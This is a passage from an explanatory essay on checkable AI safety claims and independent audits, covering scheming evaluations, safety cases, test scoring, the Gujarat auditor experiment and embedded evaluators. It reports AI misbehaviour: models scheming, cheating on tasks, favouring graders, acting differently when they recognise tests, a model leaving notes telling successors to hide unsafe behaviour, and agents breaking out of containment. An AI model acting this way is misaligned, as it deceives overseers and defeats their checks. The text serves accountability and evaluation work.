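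The group recommended ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check, and most now exist in some form. Large developers routinely use red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Outside assessment has grown from occasional tests to small teams working inside companies. Brundage and a later group have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can support. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of the four, Goodfire, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which was also on the 2020 list. SB 53 now requires some sharing of incidents.

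Other mechanisms are less developed. Researchers complained in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) that people who find faults in AI models lacked the rewards and legal protection common in software security. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid bounties for some kinds of fault, but this is far from a general system. Audit trails, the records that let an investigator reconstruct what happened, are patchy. Industry guidance on measuring computing power exists, but OpenAI did not disclose how much it used to train o3 and o4-mini, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The remaining three mechanisms (privacy-preserving training methods, secure chips and public funding of computing time for academics) also exist but are less relevant to the claims in a system card.

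### Rewriting a vague assurance

A claim that outsiders can check has six parts:

- the system and version it covers
- the threshold that separates a pass from a failure
- the method of testing
- the evidence, and who holds it
- the conditions under which the claim lapses
- the results that would refute it

Suppose a company announces, "Our new assistant is safe, and we have tested it rigorously." Nobody could show this to be false, because "safe" could mean almost anything.

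The company could start by naming the danger and the system: "Version 4.2 of our assistant, with its filters on, will not help anyone break into a computer network." The version matters because similar models can behave differently. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed about half as often in one setting but showed no significant difference in another. The filters matter too. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 with some of the safeguards outside the models disabled, so their results describe the models better than the products people use (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

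The claim that an AI system "will not help anyone" is checkable but almost certainly false, since no filter is perfect. An honest company needs to state a threshold, such as "will help in fewer than 1 in 100 skilled attempts".

The developer then has to say how it tested the claim. OpenAI partly did this in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It reported that neither of the models covered reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also said that it had tested capabilities with the models reasoning as long as possible, but safety with them reasoning as briefly as possible, because the brief setting covers most use. This lets a careful reader see that the safety results may not hold when the models reason for longer.

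The invented company might report that ten outside professionals made 300 attempts and none succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result therefore supports "fewer than 1 in 100" at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty failures in 30 attempts would support only "fewer than 1 in 10", though the company could describe either result as a perfect score in a press release.

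Someone also needs to keep records of the tests, because testers may discover later that they set one up wrongly. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 to find the three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Without a record of the version and configuration used in each run, a company can't tell which earlier results a mistake invalidated.

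A safety claim should expire when the facts behind it change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists events that call for new tests, including significant updates to the model, new tools such as web search, and outsiders finding ways around the safeguards.

The company should also say in advance what would prove it wrong. If the true rate were 1%, eight or more successes in 300 new attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable point at which to give up the claim. The whole statement might now read:

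> Version 4.2 of our assistant, with its filters on, gives useful help in fewer than 1 in 100 skilled attempts to make it break into a computer network. In May, ten outside professionals made 300 attempts of up to an hour each, and none succeeded. An independent evaluator, whom we name, holds the full records. This claim expires after six months, or sooner if we change the model, its filters or its tools. We will withdraw it if eight of 300 new attempts succeed, or if anyone finds a method that works repeatedly.

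Most readers still couldn't run the test. But to make this statement about an unsafe model, the company would have to falsify records that someone else holds, or gamble that nobody repeats the attempts. The statement is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the word "safe" alone.

The statement also names who has to act if the claim fails, which companies' safety documents often leave open. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 such documents from three AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear. The researchers are critical of corporate power and were interpreting the companies' language, not measuring anything, but their finding fits the vague assurance above fairly well.

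### Four claims about subversion

OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders test some much harder claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. They are about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control and aligned with the developer's aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in November, announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining them, with limits on what they can see. In the version OpenAI published, the claims are roughly these:

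1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion in use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the scoring program doesn't detect a cheat, training may reward cheating. To check the claim, Apollo Research would want the training tasks, the reward signals, samples of the model's attempts, intermediate versions of the model and an account of how the developer responded to warning signs. A task that regularly rewarded the model for getting round a control would refute the claim. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives some reason for worry. It found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly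 favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

The claim about tests depends heavily on the word "strong". Apollo's wording in October was more ambitious, since it said that tests should suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI says only that tests do not elicit it, which is easier to check but less reassuring.

A finding from July shows how much the wording of a safety claim matters. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines", which included recent OpenAI models. This comparison could be true even if all the models were dangerous. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe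 behaviour from users. The two findings are compatible, but a reader of the first alone might not expect the second.

Researchers also disagree about the quality of such tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 UK AISI report which found that many studies of scheming lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that people often exaggerated their results. Badly designed tests are poor evidence whether they suggest that a model is dangerous or harmless, but some critics took the report as a reason to dismiss alarming findings.

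The claim that a model has not attempted subversion inside the company is about the past, so it can in principle be checked against the model's logs, and a single clear case would refute it. Deciding what counts as subversion is harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of the environment meant to contain them, which looks like undermining a control. But they did so during an evaluation, and a company could say that this was not ordinary internal use. The parties would need to agree on such definitions before anyone looks at the logs.

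Apollo's October version said that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the November versions say "detectable". The November wording is considerably weaker, because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model's plan could be legible in a log that nobody reads. One way to test the October claim is to plant examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary logs and count how many the company's monitors catch.

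### How a safety case joins claims together

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators often require one before licensing a power station. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues drew on this practice, particularly a method that separates claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence might be test results or logs. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, and smaller claims support the main one. Anything the developer asserts without support is an assumption.

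Apollo's four claims could support the larger claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by subverting its developer. Laying them out like this shows how they depend on each other. For example, the strength of clean logs as evidence depends on how well the monitors that searched them detect subversion. A monitor that catches half of all attempts has a 50% chance of missing a single attempt, but only about a 3% chance of missing all of five independent ones. Clean logs could therefore be strong evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a rare, serious case.

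An argument that needs every claim to be true can also be weaker than any of its parts. If each of the four claims is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 66%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

Developers can instead offer arguments that back each other up. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes three: that a model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would prevent disaster even if it tried. (Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Balesni and Korbak, worked on the paper.) If two such arguments each have a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is only 1%. If the same flaw can break both, the chance may be close to 10%. For example,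 a model that hid its abilities during tests could break the first two arguments together, since both rely on tests.

Balesni and colleagues concluded that researchers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions these arguments need. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions. Examples include that developers have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that testers drew out the model's full abilities. A list of these assumptions would help critics more than another table of scores, because it would show them what to challenge. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment are a step towards such a list, and its claim that it has identified possible failures well enough explicitly states one of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions.

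### A precise number can still mislead

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A reader who saw only one of these figures would form a quite different idea of what the model could do depending on which one it was.

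An invented example shows how scoring can have such an effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so testers have to estimate how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If tasks have to be five times as long for success to fall from 80% to 50%, and the decline follows the usual S-shaped statistical curve, then:

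time horizon ≈ 8 hours × (successes ÷ failures)^1.16

The same 100 attempts give 8 hours, about 14 hours and about 21 hours. The gap would grow quickly with a flatter curve or more cheating.

None of these scoring rules is simply correct. Counting cheats as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how much the model can do without cheating. But a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task properly, so this rule could understate its abilities, and in a safety assessment that is more worrying than overstating them. METR made the problem visible by reporting all three figures. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) advises evaluators to examine everything an agent did, including shortcuts, and not only its final result. That is expensive, and evaluators increasingly use other AI models to read the records, but those models need checking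 too.

A small percentage can also be misleading when there are many attempts. The invented assistant's failure rate is under 1%. If people tried to misuse it a million times, even a rate of half a percent would mean 5,000 successful attempts.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Test scenarios can look artificial, and models learn from text that includes descriptions of tests. This matters even if the model has no human-like wish to deceive, because it may have learned to associate certain cues with certain kinds of answer.

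OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo to train models to avoid covert actions such as lying or sabotage. In the researchers' tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this recognition and would disappear in ordinary use, and nobody can tell how much from the 0.4% figure.

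When a model recognizes a test, the likelihood ratio of a clean result moves towards 1, because a model that would misbehave elsewhere passes too. Repeating the same test doesn't fix this, but more realistic tests help. Records of what the model did during real work also help, which is why Apollo's claims about internal use and detectable reasoning matter as much as its claim about tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. A well-written safety claim would state those settings and be limited to them.

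### Who can use what companies disclose

Outsiders can check few safety claims if developers don't publish the relevant facts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in the first edition in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the index, which used new questions in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Even so, the scores don't show that developers are steadily becoming more open.

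Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI only one of the first 29 points, which mostly concern training data and computing power. OpenAI got no credit for writing that it processes data with "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The researchers' model answer lists six steps, including removing duplicates and any overlap with test questions, and an investigator could look for each one. Another question asks how much computing power each team receives. An answer in 2024 would have done much to show whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of 20% to Superalignment.

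A high score isn't evidence that a model is safe. A company can earn the point on one question by admitting that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated.

O'Neill's point about consent forms is an objection to relying on checkable safety claims, since most people can't judge a list of data-processing steps or a safety case either.

Disclosure helps lay people indirectly, through experts who read the documents for them. Doctors could not have told from their journals that antidepressant trials were missing, but Turner and colleagues could, because a regulator held the full set. Similarly, within days of OpenAI announcing its four assessors, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read the company's internal messages.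 Anyone could understand that criticism, but few people would have read the terms to find it.

This reply seems right but incomplete, and it changes what a good disclosure looks like. A plain summary is useful to the public, but experts need the awkward details, in a form that lets them compare one company or evaluator with another. They also need to be free to publish what they find, and the public needs a way to tell independent experts from those who depend on the company.

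## External audits and the independence of auditors

People who can't judge a safety case themselves could rely on an auditor who can. In an external audit, an independent party with access to non-public information verifies a company's claims and practices. Shareholders have relied on audits of company accounts since the nineteenth century. The long record of good and bad audits suggests that auditors' incentives matter at least as much as their skill, because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

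### How an audit differs from a test

Outsiders check AI developers in several ways, and people often call all of them audits. A model test measures how a model performs on set tasks. METR's time horizon is one example. Red-teamers who get a model to misbehave have shown that it has a weakness, but if they fail, they may just have run out of time. Someone who reviews a company's own risk report judges whether the conclusions follow from the evidence the company chose to include.

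An auditor can use all of these methods but also has to check whether the company's claims about itself are true. Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model before its safety team has signed off. Testing the model couldn't confirm that, but an auditor could pick ten past releases, compare the sign-off dates with the release dates, and ask engineers in private whether anyone had ever signed off early under pressure.

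The line between an audit and other kinds of review is not sharp. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AI audits because METR saw material that the public could not. They concede that some other professions would not call such limited work an audit.

### Enron and its auditor

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships that it controlled. Shortly before the bankruptcy, it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, in accounts that Andersen had approved every year.

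Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues see two separate problems: Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators began examining the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

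Congress responded to the scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and it required a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

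Each year the PCAOB examines 50 to 60 audits at each of the four largest firms, according to Mondaq's *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*, which reports a talk by a PCAOB board member. Inspectors pick audits that look risky rather than a random sample. They also look at how a firm trains and pays its partners, since pay affects the choices partners make on every audit.

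In 2023 inspectors concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest firms. The clients' accounts may still have been correct, but the auditors had not done enough to know. Inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary audits fail.

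Foreign companies listed in the United States provide better evidence that inspection helps, because some governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

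Inspection works less well when auditors know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for those audits. The board has probably made auditors more careful, but some have focused on passing inspections.

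### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Listed companies still pay their auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, so we can't learn from the law's effects what would happen if they stopped paying them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to testing this.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, though a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors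 had evidently not taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They chose about half of 473 factories at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
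- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some of those factories so the researchers could compare the two systems.

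| Result | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors were clearly inventing figures that wouldn't attract attention. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories under the reformed system. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors signing up.

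The change makes a pass much stronger evidence that a reading is within the limits. Under the usual system, back-checks found about 56% of readings within the limits. If auditors correctly passed all of these, they also passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limits, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. At the reformed system's rate of false reports, they would have passed only about 12% of the bad readings, for a ratio of about 8. After a pass, the hypothetical reader who starts out 60% confident would be about 70% confident under the usual system and about 92% under the reformed one. Both confidence levels are best cases, since auditors may also have failed some readings that were within the limits.

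Factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other factories, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had shut off water or power at least once to about one factory in ten, so the factories had good reason to fear a truthful report.

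The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee, and without back-checks a factory could bribe the auditor it was given.

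The study persuaded the regulator to change its rules. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, dates the revised scheme to January 2015.

### Which parts could transfer to AI

Central payment would transfer most easily, since it needs only a fund and someone trustworthy to run it. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can assess frontier models, and one that specialises in biological weapons can't easily stand in for one that specialises in deceptive models. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms with broadly similar skills. A third party could still choose the auditor from those with the right skills, which would at least stop a developer from picking a lenient one.

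Back-checks suit some parts of an AI audit very well. For example, a second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that a separate auditor with the same access should sometimes repeat an audit. But a second team can't check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by measuring it again. Two auditors might both call the probability "low" because they share a mistaken assumption, and paying them a bonus for agreeing would encourage this.

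The effect on emissions may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator that enforced them, but AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds, so a truthful audit may have fewer consequences. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

The proposal Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour that neither developers nor users intended, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, rather than just one model.

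They want this breadth because an audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still give the wrong impression. A developer might control its public chatbot well while its own staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. It might also relax a filter soon after the audit ends. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out in small steps once it controls other software. And a company that protects its public service may store its model weights carelessly, which could let a thief run the model without safeguards.

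Auditors would need to see training records, internal risk assessments, incident reports and meeting notes, and to interview staff. To protect trade secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on computers it supplies and monitors. But the company should not be able to watch their tests or train its models on them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

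The independence rules mostly come from accounting. A lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, an audit firm could not sell consulting to the companies it audits, and the fee could not depend on the result. People who moved between developers and audit firms would have to wait before working on an audit. Audit firms also could not rely on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but an auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI auditors.

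Rules about an auditor's clients don't cover an auditor's owners. Private equity firms now invest in accounting firms, so the same investor can control an auditor and a company that needs an audit. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has proposed restrictions, as Knickrehm (2026) explains in *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes To Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments*. An AI audit firm would have a similar conflict of interest if its main investor also held a large stake in a developer.

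### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues designed the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | Example of what they could conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
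| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, from the outside; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Dangers that take great skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
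| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; full safety cases; samples of training logs; staff in several departments | They reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for this release | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | They can see every major training run, and records of computing power rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
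| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

In January 2026 the group called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. It set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but the group guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety. Outside evaluators have since begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which may take practice beyond AAL-1.

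An AAL describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. But people who read "passed an AAL-3 audit" in a press release would probably take it as a safety rating.

Auditors at AAL-2 would have had a fair chance of hearing what Boeing's authorised representatives knew, because they compare written policy with what staff say happens in practice. They would have been less likely to catch Volkswagen, because at that level they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Financial auditors have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the public expects more of auditors than they promise.

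An AAL-1 audit is least useful to people who distrust the developer. If auditors at this level endorsed Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment, they could say that the evidence they had seen supported it, but not that they had seen all the important evidence.

Published audits may also look better than their first drafts, because the proposal lets a developer fix problems before the results come out. Fixing them is good for safety, but nearly every published audit may then be favourable. Readers would learn more if each report listed the problems the auditors first found and how long the developer took to fix them.

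### Who should pay the auditor

AI evaluators currently rely on payments from developers and charitable grants. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without choosing between them, and say progress towards independent funding should come by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Simple, and already common | The auditor may soften its findings to keep the client |
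| Charities | No sale depends on the result | Money is limited, and donors may have interests of their own |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their policies may cap or exclude the worst harms |
| Business customers | They want to know about faults that could hurt them | They have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers |
| A levy on all developers | No developer can save money by avoiding audits | The industry may control the body that spends the levy |
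| A fund run by a regulator | Closest to what worked in Gujarat | The regulator needs skill and independence of its own |

Credit ratings provide some evidence about audits that developers pay for. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

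Brundage and colleagues favour a closer look at insurers and regulators as payers. Insurers do have a reason to measure risks accurately, but only up to the amount they might have to pay out. An insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a far larger catastrophe. The group accepts that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. (Two of the many contributors to the paper work for an AI insurance business.)

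Changing who pays evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers for access. An evaluator funded by a charity needs the developer's permission to test the next model before its release, and a harsh report on the last model might make that permission harder to get. An evaluator is securely independent only if the developer cannot cut off its income or its access.

### Audits as rituals

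Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, thought that audits often comfort people without checking much. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) looked at how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, such as the quality of teaching, so they inspect the organisation's system for managing it. Organisations respond by producing paperwork that auditors can easily inspect. Some keep it separate from their real work, while in others it gradually takes over. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing can do the job.

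Much of this fits the AI proposal well. At AAL-1, auditors learn about the organisation largely from an organisation chart, a list of key staff, written statements and some interviews. A developer could make all of these look good while its managers ignored the safety team. The proposal's remedy for auditors' failures is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which is the sort of response Power described. O'Neill's point that every system of checking ends in trusting somebody applies to that body too.

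Brundage and colleagues warn several times against box-ticking. Their main defence is to have auditors test the models directly, using private tests that developers can't prepare for, and to let auditors change direction when they find something odd. This answers Power's concern fairly well for dangers that tests can reveal. It works less well for matters such as a company's safety culture, where auditors must rely mostly on documents and interviews.

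Gujarat's usual audit system was a ritual in Power's sense. Factories bought reports, auditors filled in plausible numbers, and the regulator barely read them. But the reformed audits changed what factories emitted, so audits can be more than a ritual. They became useful when somebody measured the pollution again and the auditor had nothing to gain from a false figure. People could therefore judge AI audits by whether they ever lead to a delayed release, an expensive repair or other burden for the developer. If years of audits produced only reassurance, Power's description would probably fit them.

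### Too few auditors, and calls to accredit them

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI in January 2026. METR employed roughly 21 to 50 people, Apollo Research employed 15 to 20, and the British government's institute had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues think these organisations could cover most developers at the lower levels with help from universities and other professions, but could not quickly provide the highest level for all developers.

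The shortage makes the independence rules harder to apply. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Excluding them all may leave too few competent auditors, but admitting them gives the public reason to doubt the results. As a compromise, the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties. It would also require experts to disclose any shares they own.

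A law that suddenly required audits of every developer could make matters worse, because developers would need certificates faster than careful auditors could supply them, and careless firms would supply the rest. Brundage and colleagues want to raise the requirements as the supply of auditors grows, and propose an accreditation programme with basic and specialist qualifications.

Established audit firms have started to ask for accreditation as well. In September 2026 six technology companies promised at the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that their agreement set no testing standards and named no auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, called for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. Another auditor's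 commentary in Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), says that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

These firms stand to gain from accreditation, which would restrict competition and might allow them to charge more. Its requirements could also favour large firms used to checking companies' controls, and disadvantage small research groups that understand the models better. Professions often ask for this sort of recognition. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *The IIA Calls for Modernizing SOX to Strengthen Investor Protection* (2026) asks Congress to include a definition of internal auditing in any revision of Sarbanes-Oxley.

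Still, the firms are right about undercutting. In Gujarat an honest auditor would have had to charge far more than the going rate, and few factories wanted to pay extra for an unfavourable report. But all of those auditors were already certified. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little about competent ones who have a reason not to do the work properly. Desai's request for independent reviews of auditors' work is more promising, because it would expose firms like hers to something like a back-check.

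## What outside evaluators may see and publish inside AI companies

Even an auditor with no reason to lie can't report what a company never showed her or publish what her contract forbids. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and, at least in principle, have nearly the same access as an employee. The terms vary widely between evaluators, and how much weight an evaluator's approval deserves depends largely on them.

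An invented example shows how much the right to publish matters. The strict auditor from earlier passes 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, so her pass raises the reader's confidence from 60% to about 87%. Suppose the developer negotiates over the wording and gets half of her unfavourable reports softened into favourable ones. Her published verdict is then favourable for 95% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones, so a favourable verdict raises the reader's confidence from 60% to only about 70%.

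If a developer can block reports but not alter them, the favourable reports that appear are as reliable as before, but the unfavourable ones go unpublished. A reader who knew that the auditor had examined a model and published nothing could infer that the verdict was bad, and her confidence would fall to about 16%. If she didn't know about the audit, her confidence would stay near 60%. An evaluator's right to tell the public that an assessment took place, and what the company held back, can therefore be very valuable even when the findings stay private.

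OpenAI used to require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing their research, according to contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. The contracts treated their own terms and the output of unreleased models as confidential.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

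Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every use of it.

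Outside testing is weaker still when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's inner workings.

Apollo would benefit from such access, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation, so testing the finished product would have been too late to prevent it. Nobody can buy a model that is still in training, unlike the Volkswagen the West Virginia engineers tested.

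Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. METR and Redwood Research had so many records to review in their six days at OpenAI that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes investigator Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give their findings little weight.

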